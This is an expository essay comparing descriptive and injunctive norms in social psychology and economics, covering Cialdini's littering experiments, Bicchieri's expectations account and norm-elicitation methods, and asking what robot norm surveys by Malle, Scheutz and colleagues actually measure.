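# Descriptive and Injunctive Norms in Surveys That Teach Robots Social Norms

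## Two kinds of social norm and how robots are taught norms by survey

Social norms are the standards of conduct that members of a group share. Social scientists use the term both for what people in the group commonly do and for what they demand of one another. The two usually coincide, but not always. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), a paper on what a robot would have to know about norms to live among people, gives the example of a coffee shop. Many customers put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it or minds if someone drinks it black. Customers also stand in line to order, and they do demand this of one another, so someone who walks straight to the counter can expect a complaint.

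A robot working in that shop would need to treat the two practices differently. It would pour milk into every cup if it thought milk was obligatory, and it might push in whenever that saved time if it thought queueing was only a habit. Researchers who want robots to follow norms often begin by asking people what the norms are, so what the robot learns depends on exactly what they ask.

### Cialdini's distinction

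The usual names for the two kinds, descriptive and injunctive norms, come from the social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. At the time, some psychologists thought the concept of norms was indispensable for explaining behavior, while others thought it was vague and often contradictory. Cialdini thought the trouble arose partly because "norm" could mean either what people do or what they ought to do, and each meaning went with a different reason for acting.

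A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do in a given situation, or what others believe they do. It influences people because it is evidence of what works. Cialdini and colleagues explain the reasoning: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority saves thought and usually turns out well. People do it even when there is nothing to approve or disapprove of, such as when they choose a consumer product or look up at the sky because others do.

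An *injunctive norm* is what most people in a group approve of, disapprove of or demand in a given situation. Here the motive is social reward and punishment. A *sanction* is any response that rewards following a rule or penalizes breaking it, from a frown to exclusion from the group, and the prospect of sanctions is what gives an injunctive norm its pull. (The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has since recast the distinction in terms of what people expect others to do and to demand.)

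In these terms, taking milk in coffee is a descriptive norm wherever most customers do it, but there is no injunctive norm about it. Queueing is both a descriptive and an injunctive norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz use the word "norm" more narrowly. For them, an instruction to do or not do something is a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and also demand that others follow it. Under this definition, taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm. The disagreement is only about words, but it can confuse anyone who reads both literatures, because a roboticist may not count what a psychologist calls a descriptive norm as a norm.

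The two kinds of norm can also conflict. Most people disapprove of littering, yet some places are full of litter. Cialdini's team chose to study littering partly for this reason. They used it to test a second idea, that a norm guides behavior mainly when something has drawn a person's attention to it, which gave their *focus theory* its name. If this idea is right, people in a place where practice and approval conflict should follow whichever one they have in mind.

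### The littering experiments

The first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, with 139 visitors returning to their cars. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups, to suggest that people did or didn't litter there. As each visitor came out of the elevator, an accomplice approached and, half the time, dropped a large handbill in plain view. Otherwise the accomplice walked past carrying nothing. Each visitor then found a handbill under the car's windshield wiper, partly blocking the driver's view. There were no bins nearby, and a hidden observer noted whether the driver threw the handbill on the ground or took it along.

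Drivers littered far more on the dirty floor than on the clean one, 41% against 11%. The gap was wider when the accomplice dropped a handbill than when the accomplice merely walked by. Dropping the handbill raised littering from 32% to 54% on the dirty floor and lowered it from 14% to 6% on the clean one.

The fall in littering is surprising because these drivers had just watched someone litter and get away with it. If people simply imitated others, more of them would have littered. Cialdini's explanation is that the accomplice drew attention to the descriptive norm by breaking it. On his account, the falling handbill made the drivers look at the floor, and the clean floor was evidence that almost everybody else kept their litter. Reluctance to spoil a clean place does not explain the fall, since one sheet already lay on the floor and a second would do less harm.

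The statistics clearly show that the accomplice's effect depended on whether the floor was clean or littered, but neither the rise from 32% to 54% nor the fall from 14% to 6% was statistically significant by itself. Littering in the clean garage was already so rare that it had little room to fall.

The team therefore tried again with a single piece of litter instead of a litterer. In an amusement park, they gave handbills to 358 visitors, who then turned a corner onto a path with between zero and sixteen handbills on the ground. When the path was clean, 18% of visitors littered, compared with 10% when there was one handbill on the ground and about 40% on the most littered paths. The dip at one handbill was again not statistically significant, but a similar dip was significant in a women's dormitory, where 484 residents found fliers in their mailboxes. There, 10.7% dropped the flier when the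 floor was clean, 3.6% when it held one hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% when it held the rind and a lot of other rubbish.

The results so far concern descriptive norms, but the researchers found a way to study the injunctive norm by accident. On a windy day during the garage experiment, the scattered litter blew into a line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it there. Almost none of the drivers who saw the accomplice litter that day did the same. The researchers then recreated the accident with 127 hospital visitors, sweeping the litter into three large piles for some of them as a sign that somebody objected to littering. Among visitors who found the litter scattered, 45% of those who saw the accomplice drop a handbill littered, against 33% of those who did not, while among those who found it in piles the figures were 18% and 29%. The difference between these two shifts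 was again significant, but neither shift was significant on its own.

In the last experiment of the series, library visitors found a handbill with one of five messages on their windshields, and nobody littered in front of them. Of those whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% threw it on the ground, compared with 25% of those whose handbill recommended an art museum. The rates for messages about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in between, and were lower the closer students had rated the norm to the one against littering.

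Cialdini's team acknowledged a gap in this evidence, because they could not check what people in a parking garage were attending to. A lone piece of litter might have reminded people that others disapprove of littering, which would make it a cue to the injunctive norm after all. The team judged that their data most clearly supported injunctive norms, the kind that other social scientists had doubted.

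*The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) compares the two kinds of norm. In a library parking lot that was either clean or littered, 173 visitors encountered an accomplice who dropped a fast-food bag, picked one up, or just walked by. Dropping a bag drew attention to what people did there, while picking one up showed disapproval of those who litter. The table gives the share of drivers who then littered in this experiment and in the first experiment of 1990.

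| Experiment | What the accomplice did | Clean setting | Littered setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, hospital garage | Walked by | 14% | 32% |
| | Dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |
| Reno and colleagues, library parking lot | Walked by | 37% | 38% |
| | Dropped a bag | 11% | 30% |
| | Picked up a bag | 7% | 4% |

Drawing attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering on both clean and dirty ground, while drawing attention to the descriptive norm reduced it only on clean ground. Drivers who saw the accomplice merely walk by littered at the same rate on both, as if they had not noticed the condition of the ground. Unlike in 1990, seeing someone litter on dirty ground did not raise littering above the control rate. The researchers suggested that this may be because people learn little about what others do with handbills from seeing someone drop a paper bag.

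In their second experiment, Reno's team moved the accomplice from the parking lot to a path behind a brick wall. Seeing someone pick up litter still reduced littering. Across both locations, 6.7% of those who saw it littered afterwards, compared with 22% of the others. A third experiment compared both kinds of norm in the two locations and found that the descriptive norm's influence was much less general than the injunctive norm's. The team had expected this because what people do varies from place to place, while what a culture approves or disapproves of changes little.

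The distinction matters in practice when writing signs. Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to warn visitors that thieves were carrying off 14 tons of fossil wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested signs of this sort by laying out marked pieces of wood along three paths and counting how many disappeared. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces when a sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and 1.67% when a sign asked them not to remove it. They took about 5% with each of two positively worded signs, one saying that past visitors had left the wood alone and the other asking people to leave it. The experiment had no condition without a sign, so it doesn't show whether the least effective sign led to more theft than having no sign at all. The injunctive signs were also requests from the park, which is not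 quite the same as information about what other visitors approve of.

Injunctive norms influence environmental behavior about as much as descriptive norms do, according to *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues. The chapter cites Helferich and colleagues (2023), who pooled 572 articles on the subject from 56 countries.

*Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) repeated parts of *A focus theory of normative conduct* with mixed results. People again littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but the effect of a single piece of litter ran contrary to the original finding. This weakens the case for focus theory, because the results with the lone handbill and the watermelon rind were the evidence that distinguished it from plain imitation. It matters less for the distinction between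 the two kinds of norm, which requires only that people can hold separate beliefs about what others do and what others approve of.

There is some direct evidence that survey questions about the descriptive and injunctive norms for the same action can get different answers. Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed online participants images of clean and littered places and asked about each norm separately. Participants thought littering was less common at a lake or on a hiking trail than in built-up places such as a parking garage, but their answers about disapproval did not differ between natural and built-up places. The study relied on reactions to images on a screen and measured intentions to litter, whereas Cialdini's team had counted litter.

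### From survey answers to a robot's list of norms

Writing out every norm for a robot by hand is cumbersome, and a robot that only watches people may draw the wrong lesson from what it sees. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) start with a survey instead. The designers first decide which community the robot will join and in what role, such as a nurse's assistant. They then show people a picture of a setting, such as a restaurant or a library, and ask about actions in it. In one version, people type whatever comes to mind as things one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". In another, they press Yes or No for each of a series of candidate actions. The researchers merge answers that differ only in wording ("read", "read a book"), count how many people gave each one, and rank them. The pooled answers form a "Starting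 Norm Base", a list of norms for each setting. Training materials, hospital manuals and interviews can add to it.

The robot then uses the list to plan. It has to recognize its setting, so that it retrieves the library's norms in the library, and identify the type of each norm. A *prescription* requires an action, a *prohibition* forbids it, and a *permission* allows it without requiring it. In Malle, Bello and Scheutz's 2019 scheme, a prescription gives the robot a goal, whose priority depends on how strongly the community demands the action. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal when some step or consequence would violate the prohibition. A permission leaves the robot's existing goals unchanged. For a robot on its way to fetch coffee, "wait in line" would become a goal, and "reach over the counter" would rule out a plan, while "add milk" should change nothing unless the customer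 has asked for it. Before the robot meets the public, people play a game with the software in which it proposes a sequence of actions for a setting and revises the list based on their feedback.

*Prevalence* is the share of a community that behaves in a given way, while *consensus* is the share of survey respondents who give the same answer about a norm. Suppose that nine in ten respondents answer that one must be silent in a library, and that a third of the people in the library are whispering. Consensus is then 90%, and the prevalence of silence is about 67%. Only a count of the people in the library could supply the second figure. Robotics papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Malle and colleagues define prevalence as the extent to which a community obeys a norm, but in their Yes-or-No task they measure it by the share of participants who call a norm applicable, which is consensus.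 That share may track behavior closely, but the survey provides no way to check.

A robot can also use this approach on a much smaller scale by asking the questions itself. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper identified the kind of place it was in, then asked a person three questions about whether particular robot actions were permissible there, which took about ten seconds. It stored the answers as norms for that kind of place. The person was the experimenter, who drew on earlier studies of norm learning to answer, so the test showed that a robot could collect and store such answers but not how well they would match a community's views.

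Other researchers do not use survey questions. *NormGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an artificial agent joins an unfamiliar community, pursues a task there, and has 200 steps to infer a norm that nobody has told it. The agent can learn from its own behavior, the behavior of others, and the sanctions that community members impose in public. It therefore gets evidence of what members do separately from evidence of what they disapprove of. A survey respondent who presses Yes has already combined the two, and the robot cannot see how.

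When "wait in line" appears near the top of a robot's list, respondents may have given that answer because they have seen most customers queue, because they would object to anyone who did not, or for both reasons. The reason makes no practical difference for queueing, which is both common and expected. It does matter for adding milk, which is common but not expected. A question about what people usually do in a coffee shop should produce answers that mention milk, and a question about what they are supposed to do there should not, provided that respondents distinguish between the two. Cialdini's team thought the two were easy to confuse because what people approve of is so often what they do. It is therefore unclear which kind of norm a list made from such answers contains.

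## Bicchieri's account: what people expect others to do and to demand

A customer who says that people are supposed to stand in line may think so herself, or may only expect the other customers to think so. Cialdini's distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms doesn't separate these two possibilities. Cristina Bicchieri treats them as different beliefs with different effects on behavior, and her theory implies a separate survey question for each.

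### The definition

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what the members of a group believe and prefer, rather than by what an observer can see them do. A rule is a social norm if enough members meet the following conditions, as Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate them:

- *Contingency.* The person knows that the rule exists and that it applies to the situation she is in.
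- *Conditional preference.* She prefers to follow the rule provided that she holds two expectations. Her *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough other people follow it. Her *normative expectation* is the belief that enough other people think she ought to follow it.

The definition gives no figure for "enough". *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, also gives Bicchieri's version with sanctions, in which the person believes that the others want her to follow the rule and may punish her if she doesn't. Sanctions are optional. People may enforce a social norm with gossip, open criticism or ostracism, or not at all, whereas the law has formal penalties.

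In the coffee shop, queueing is a social norm if enough customers know the rule and are willing to stand in line as long as they think the others do so and expect it of them. A customer who arrives to find a crowd pushing toward the counter may well push too. She is still willing to queue under those conditions, but she no longer believes the others are following the rule.

A norm can therefore exist without anybody being seen to follow it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972. The Ik repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and be owed a favor, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share the catch with. They hid because they had a norm of sharing, but someone counting acts of sharing would have concluded that they had none. Prohibitions are also hard to detect from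 behavior. Where people obey a rule against staring at strangers, an observer sees no staring and cannot tell whether the rule or a lack of interest explains its absence.

Bicchieri calls her definition a rational reconstruction and does not claim that people go through these conditions in their heads. She thinks people mostly follow norms automatically and become aware of their expectations only when something violates those expectations. To test whether a preference is conditional, she asks what a person would do if the expectations were false. Someone who tells the truth out of habit could imagine a world in which everybody else lies. If she decides it would be foolish to stay honest there, her preference for honesty was conditional all along, even if she had never thought about it.

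The theory also has a mathematical form. Where a norm applies, Bicchieri and Sontuoso give the value of an outcome to a person as

*U* = *π* − *k* × *L*

where *π* is her material payoff, *L* is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone else who is following it, and *k* is a number, zero or more, for how much she cares about the norm. Suppose she has $10 to divide with a stranger and the norm is to split it equally. Keeping everything gives her 10 − 5*k*, because the stranger is $5 worse off than the norm would have left him, while sharing equally gives her 5. She will share if *k* is greater than 1. In a later version, Bicchieri and Sontuoso multiply the norm term by a switch, which is 1 if she believes that every other player will follow some rule and 0 if she does not. At 0 the norm term disappears and she cares only about the money, however large *k* is.

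### Habits, conventions and moral rules

Most shared behaviors are not social norms in this sense. Bicchieri classifies these other behaviors by what a person's preference depends on.

| Kind of behavior | What the preference to go along with it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | Neither expectation | Brushing one's teeth in the morning |
| Moral rule | Not necessarily either expectation | Not harming innocent people |
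| Descriptive norm, in Bicchieri's sense | Empirical expectation | Following a fashion |
| Convention | Empirical expectation | Driving on the right |
| Social norm | Both expectations | Sharing fairly |

Bicchieri says she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to. But she would not ask for a salary that reflected her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

Following fashions and traffic rules takes little sacrifice. A driver mainly wants to be on the same side of the road as everyone else and doesn't much care which side that is, so knowing what others do is reason enough to do the same. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Social norms, by contrast, apply in *mixed-motive games*, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. In a queue, for example, everyone benefits from an orderly line,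 but each person would benefit from skipping it. Bicchieri claims that a norm turns such a situation into a coordination game. People who prefer to cooperate if others do will cooperate as long as they are confident that others will, and go back to looking after themselves when they lose that confidence.

Moral rules are harder to tell apart from social norms, because people can feel guilty about breaking either. For Bicchieri, guilt only reinforces a social norm and is never the whole reason for following it. On her account, a person is following a moral rule if they would continue even after they stopped expecting others to comply or to mind a violation.

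### Where Bicchieri departs from Cialdini

Cialdini's pair of terms does not capture these distinctions. In *Measuring Social Norms*, a set of slides on survey methods, Bicchieri calls it "too inclusive" for anyone who wants to change behavior. Using an umbrella in the rain and driving on the right are both descriptive norms for Cialdini, since most people do both. But people would use umbrellas even if nobody else did, while all but reckless drivers would switch to the left if everyone else drove there. Bicchieri reserves the term "descriptive norm" for behavior that people adopt because others do.

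The injunctive side has a similar problem, because "people ought to queue" can express either of two beliefs. A *personal normative belief* is what a person herself thinks people ought to do. A *normative expectation* is her belief about what others think people ought to do. The two often agree but can differ, and people can be wrong about one another's opinions. Bicchieri describes a country where many individuals condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Knowing that a citizen there condemns bribery would not tell us whether she will pay a bribe.

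A normative expectation also does not prove that there is a social norm, even when everybody shares it. If nearly everyone in a village believes that their neighbors think it wrong to relieve oneself in the open, there is probably a norm, but each of them might use a toilet even without that belief, for moral reasons or to avoid disease. Bicchieri concludes that researchers also have to find out whether behavior depends on the expectations.

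### Separate questions for separate beliefs

Bicchieri's slides work through the questions using the example of sanitation. The table below adapts them to the coffee shop.

| What the question measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Do you stand in line here? |
| Empirical expectation | Out of every ten customers, how many stand in line? |
| Personal normative belief | Is it wrong to walk straight to the counter? |
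| Normative expectation | Out of every ten customers, how many would say that it is wrong? |
| Expected sanction | What would happen to a customer who walked straight to the counter? |
| Conditional preference | Would you still stand in line if most customers did not? What if hardly anyone thought it was wrong to skip the line? |

Adding up a sample's answers about their own behavior gives an estimate of how common the behavior is. Their answers about other customers show only how common they believe it is. Bicchieri recommends asking about people's own behavior first, so that the researcher can check their guesses about others against the results and pay for accurate ones. She does the same with opinions, asking people what they think is wrong and then what they think most of the others answered. The questions also have to specify whose behavior and opinions count. Bicchieri calls these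 people the respondent's *reference network*, and they may be neighbors, family or the people the respondent most respects.

People may not admit to behavior or opinions that embarrass them. One remedy in the slides uses a die. Each respondent secretly picks a number from one to six and then rolls. If her number comes up, she says she engages in the behavior, whether or not she does. Otherwise she answers honestly. The interviewer can't tell why a particular person said yes, but the researcher knows that about a sixth of the sample said it because of the die. If 40% say yes, the true share is about 28%.

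Conditional preference is the hardest thing to measure. Bicchieri asks respondents what they would do in four imagined versions of their community, in which either 90% or 10% of people relieve themselves in the open and either 90% or 10% say that this is wrong. Someone who would use a toilet in all four has an unconditional preference, from habit or conviction. Someone whose answer changes with what the neighbors do, but not with what the neighbors think, is following a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense. If there is a social norm, people can be expected to use toilets when most others both do so and think it right, and some can be expected to stop when either is no longer true.

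Imagining such worlds is difficult, particularly for people with little schooling, so Bicchieri also offers the questions as stories about someone else. In one, Mr. Afridi has always relieved himself in the open, as 90% of his community used to, and respondents judge how likely he is to continue now that only 10% do. This version is easier to answer but harder to write well, and it takes longer. Both versions also rely on people's predictions of behavior, which may differ from what they would actually do.

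In an online experiment reported in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* (Plaß, 2025), answers to these questions differed widely even though there was a clear norm. British participants decided how to divide £2.50 with another person, and Plaß counted giving £1 or £1.25 as fair. In the basic version, with 111 participants, 74% gave a fair share. While 95% thought that doing so was appropriate and 96% expected most others to think so, only 63% expected others to do it. A survey that asked only what is appropriate would therefore have found near-unanimous approval of fair sharing, but would not have measured how many people shared fairly or expected others to.

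### When the two expectations conflict

Plaß's game is a version of the *dictator game*, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with a second player, who has no say. Economists use dictator games to study norms because the dictator has no material reason to give anything away. Bicchieri and Xiao used one in *Do the right thing* (a 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) to find out which of the two expectations matters more.

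They gave the dictators messages about what other dictators had chosen or about what other dictators thought one ought to do. Some messages pointed toward selfishness and others toward fairness, and in some groups the two kinds of information conflicted. In those groups, dictators' expectations about what others would do predicted their own choices. In the published version, their expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for what they expected others to do.

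This is roughly what Bicchieri's definition predicts for someone who hears that others approve of fairness but act selfishly. Such a person prefers to be fair only if she expects others both to act fairly and to think she should, and she no longer expects them to act fairly. Bicchieri's slides suggest two reasons why what others do matters more than what they approve of. Seeing others ignore a rule makes people doubt that anyone really takes it seriously, and people are rarely punished for doing what everyone else does.

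The result should not be stretched too far. As Plaß points out, every group in the experiment received some message about norms, so there is no neutral group to show how dictators would have behaved without one. A non-significant effect is also not proof of no effect. And the finding seems to conflict with the littering experiment by Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, in which drivers who had seen someone pick up a bag hardly littered even where the ground was covered in litter. The difference may lie in the cost, since taking a handbill home is a small sacrifice and giving away half one's money is a larger one. It may also matter that the drivers saw a person act on the norm, while the dictators only learned of an opinion. Neither experiment was designed to settle this. (What a robot should do when few people comply is a different matter, because it concerns what the robot ought to do rather than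 what people will do.)

### Two ways of paying people to report a norm

The cheapest way to measure normative expectations is to ask people how most others would rate an action. Görges and Nosenzo (2020) call this the belief survey in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*. They worry that respondents will put little effort into guessing what others think and will instead give their own opinion, because it comes to mind more easily. Economists have therefore developed methods that pay people for good guesses.

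In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008; final version 2013), Krupka and Weber pay respondents for agreeing with one another.

1. Respondents read about a person facing a choice, together with a list of everything that person could do.
2. They rate each action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate".
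3. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one that most respondents gave.
4. The researchers average the ratings of each action and treat the result as the norm.

Respondents therefore have a reason to set aside their private opinions and give the rating they expect others to give. The payment doesn't favor any particular rating, so they need a common point of reference, and Krupka and Weber argue that the obvious one is the group's shared view of what is appropriate. They left out a neutral rating because respondents might have chosen it merely as an easy way to match each other's answers.

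The method produces a rating for every available action instead of a single rule. Krupka and Weber assume that people weigh these ratings against money, so that the value of an action *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*)

where *V*(*π*(*a*)) is the value the person puts on the money it earns her, *N*(*a*) is its social appropriateness, which is negative for inappropriate actions, and *γ* is how much she cares about appropriateness. By comparing the ratings with choices that people actually make, researchers can estimate how much money somebody would give up to move one step up the scale.

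Krupka and Weber tested the method on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator may give money or take it. The possible final divisions are the same in both, so a person who cared only about money would behave the same way in each. The 115 people who rated the actions considered an equal split the most appropriate choice in both games, but they judged it worse to leave the other player with a small amount when that meant taking money from him. Other participants then played the games. More of them split the money equally in the bully version, and among those who did not, more kept everything. Asking raters only for the best action would have shown the same norm in both games.

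The two-step method comes from Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator experiment. Participants first said, yes or no, whether they thought dividers should split the money approximately equally. This measured their personal normative beliefs, and they earned nothing for answering because there is no way to check an opinion. They then guessed how many people in the room had said yes, and earned money if they were right. These guesses measured their normative expectations. Later studies have extended the method to several actions and to the four-point scale.

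Each method has a weakness that the other avoids. In Krupka and Weber's game, respondents guess what others will guess, and those others are guessing too, so it isn't clear whether the answers reflect beliefs about opinions or beliefs about beliefs about opinions. Respondents could also agree on something other than the norm. Görges and Nosenzo mention a study of driving speeds by Lane and colleagues, where respondents might have rated every speed below the legal limit appropriate and every speed above it inappropriate, regardless of what drivers think, although Lane's team found little sign of this. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tried to mislead respondents by attaching large smiley faces to some of the ratings. The faces affected answers only where there was no clear norm, and Charness and colleagues report that a second study did not replicate the effect.

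In the two-step method, respondents guess answers that others have already given, which removes the circularity. The method also shows where personal beliefs and normative expectations differ. But researchers have variously asked in the opening question what is "fair", what one "should" do or what is "appropriate", and Charness and colleagues warn that the choice of word affects which norm a survey finds. They also note that the method can indicate a norm where none exists, if respondents have to name one right action when all the options are neutral. For example, customers asked to choose the most appropriate way to drink coffee might mostly say "with milk", although nobody minds how anyone drinks it.

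### The objection from social desirability

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It affects all surveys about norms, but Görges and Nosenzo explain why it could especially distort the two-step method. They imagine a society in which people privately disapprove of contraception before marriage and know that most others do too. In the first step, respondents say that contraception is appropriate because that seems the more desirable answer. In the second, they earn money for guessing what others answered, not what others believe. They assume that others adjusted their answers as they did, and correctly predict a majority in favor. The researcher then reports a norm that no one holds or thinks anyone else holds.

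(The unpaid belief survey has its own version of the problem. A passenger who never wore a mask on the bus during the pandemic might claim that most people found this acceptable, in order to excuse himself.)

In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) tested the objection by trying to produce the bias. Participants gave opinions about a variant of the dictator game, and the researchers varied the threat that third-party monitors would sanction them. In one condition, the threat gave respondents a motive to misreport their beliefs. The effect on the measured norm was relatively small and not statistically significant.

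This is reassuring about dictator games, but less so about sexual behavior or politics, where people have stronger reasons to hide their views. In an exploratory analysis, Aycinena and colleagues found that the bias seems to depend largely on whether respondents know that others had a reason to misreport. They conclude, according to Charness and colleagues, that the bias is a potential threat when respondents know of reasons to misreport in the first step and realize, when they guess, that others faced the same reasons. People have little to hide about everyday matters such as queueing or talking in a library, so their answers are probably not much distorted.

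### How the methods compare

The paid methods mostly give similar results. Lane and colleagues obtained consistent results from Krupka and Weber's game and from a two-step method with the same four-point scale. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough compared these two methods with a third, in which respondents spread 100 tokens over the possible actions according to each action's moral worth and then predict how others spread theirs. According to Charness and colleagues, all three methods identified norms that the researchers could confirm from outside evidence, and Krupka and Weber's method predicted behavior best.

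Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, reached a different conclusion about prediction. They had 751 Americans rate the standard and bully games in one of five ways. Some gave their own judgment of what is socially appropriate, without pay. Others guessed the most common of those judgments, with or without pay, and the rest played Krupka and Weber's game, with or without pay. All five methods showed that people consider taking worse than giving. For instance, on a scale from −1 to 1, the unpaid groups together rated leaving the other player with $4 at 0.16 when the dictator had given it, and at −0.29 when the dictator had taken $1 to reach the same division.

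The gap between the two games was about twice as large in the plain unpaid judgments as in Krupka and Weber's paid game. The plain judgments also best predicted the choices of Krupka and Weber's original players, though narrowly. Confusion may be part of the reason, since nearly half of those assigned to Krupka and Weber's game misunderstood the task at first, compared with under a tenth of those who only gave their own judgment. Huffman's team put more weight on the uncertainty of guessing what other people will guess, which may push respondents toward cautious answers.

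Personal opinions are not necessarily as good a measure of norms as any other. Huffman and colleagues asked what is *socially* appropriate, and told respondents that this meant behavior most people agree is correct or ethical. The answers therefore mixed respondents' own views with their impression of everyone else's. In a dictator game the two hardly differ. Huffman and colleagues warn that they might differ on a controversial subject, and that unpaid answers would then be more open to social desirability bias.

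The evidence on payment is mixed. It made no significant difference to the ratings in Huffman's study, but in Plaß's experiment, 41% of paid participants correctly guessed that most others considered a fair share "very appropriate", compared with 28% of unpaid participants. Across all versions of Plaß's experiment, 59% personally thought a fair share very appropriate, but only 39% expected most others to give that answer. Payment seems to affect the exact strength of a measured norm more than whether it shows approval or disapproval.

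Nearly all of these comparisons use the dictator game, where most people agree that an equal split is right. Averages are harder to interpret when people disagree. If respondents consider two different actions appropriate, the group may have one norm that permits both, or it may consist of two subgroups with different norms. Plaß found some ambiguity even about sharing money. She asked some participants about both a fair share and a low share, and a quarter of them expected others to find both appropriate. Respondents may also have the wrong group in mind. Charness and colleagues cite studies in which Democrats and Republicans drew on their own party's norms in Krupka and Weber's game only if the researchers had reminded them of their affiliation.

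Newer methods let respondents show their uncertainty. Schmidt (2025), whose work Charness and colleagues describe, gives each respondent 100 tokens to distribute over the four ratings of an action and pays for the tokens placed on the rating that receives the most tokens overall. Respondents can put all 100 on one rating if they are sure of the norm, or spread them if they are unsure. Schmidt found that people comply less with a norm when they are uncertain about it. In another recent method, respondents distribute ten points over the actions themselves, once for what others did and once for what others said one should do, so the same scale records both expectations.

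Even a perfect measure of normative expectations would not answer the last question in Bicchieri's list. Görges and Nosenzo note that neither the belief survey nor the two paid methods can show how willing people are to follow the norm they report. To learn whether customers queue because of what they expect of one another, a researcher has to ask them to imagine that those expectations were different, or change the expectations in an experiment, as Bicchieri and Xiao did.

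## What robot norm surveys ask and which norm the answers measure

Bicchieri needs half a dozen questions to find out whether a group has a social norm. Robot designers tend to ask only one or two, so their results depend heavily on the wording. Researchers mainly at Brown and Tufts universities have published both a definition of the norms a robot should learn and the surveys meant to find them, so the two can be compared.

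### Compliance and demand in one definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz count an instruction about how to act in a given context as a norm only if enough people follow it and enough demand it of each other. They call the first condition prevalence, which corresponds to a descriptive norm, and the second normative demand, which corresponds to an injunctive norm.

A rule that everyone endorses but hardly anyone follows fails the first condition, so it is not a norm under this definition, though Cialdini would still call it an injunctive norm. The definition does not require sanctions, because a community may have a norm that it has never needed to enforce.

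The definition resembles Bicchieri's, but its conditions concern what people in the community actually do and demand, while hers concern what each person expects of the others. Malle, Bello and Scheutz add that a person has a norm in mind only if she knows that both conditions hold, and complies with it only if she follows the instruction because she knows this. A customer who stands in line only because she is still reading the menu does what the norm instructs without complying with it.

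Anyone who wants to show that queueing is a norm in a coffee shop must therefore show that enough customers queue and that enough customers demand it. The first requires a count or at least an estimate of behavior, and the second requires evidence about attitudes. The definition gives no figure for "enough", but the three researchers write later in the paper that with genuine norms, "most community members comply".

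### The two survey designs

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, reported two experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 100 people saw four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach or a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as came to mind. Some typed actions that one is "allowed" to perform there, others typed actions that one is "not allowed" to perform, and the rest typed what one is "supposed" to do. The researchers defined consensus as the percentage of people who typed a given action for a scene.

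In the second experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures, each with a series of 14 actions, and answered Yes or No to the same question about every action. Seven were the actions that people in the first experiment had typed most often for that scene, and the other seven were popular answers for different scenes. The actions borrowed for the library included eating (from the beach), walking (from the cave) and washing hands (from the public bathroom). Respondents judged 97.2% of a scene's own permitted actions permissible, and 66.1% of the borrowed ones.

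*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) describes the two tasks more fully. The table shows the two wordings of the Yes-or-No question for each type of norm, and the share of Yes answers that the paper's statistical model estimated.

| Type of norm | Questions | Yes to the scene's own actions | Yes to borrowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Are you allowed to do this here?" / "Are you permitted to do this here?" | 98% | 65% |
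| Prescription | "Are you supposed to do this here?" / "Should you do this here?" | 95% | 51% |
| Prohibition | "Are you forbidden to do this here?" / "Are you not allowed to do this here?" | 83% | 68% |

It made no difference to the results which of the two versions people answered.

In their 2020 proposal for teaching norms to robots, Malle and colleagues used the same designs but concentrated on prescriptions and prohibitions. Eighty people each listed actions for four of eight scenes. On average, 77% of respondents typed the most common prescription for a scene, and the share fell quickly for less common ones. Another 100 people then judged actions supplied to them. They accepted more than 90% of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those borrowed from other scenes.

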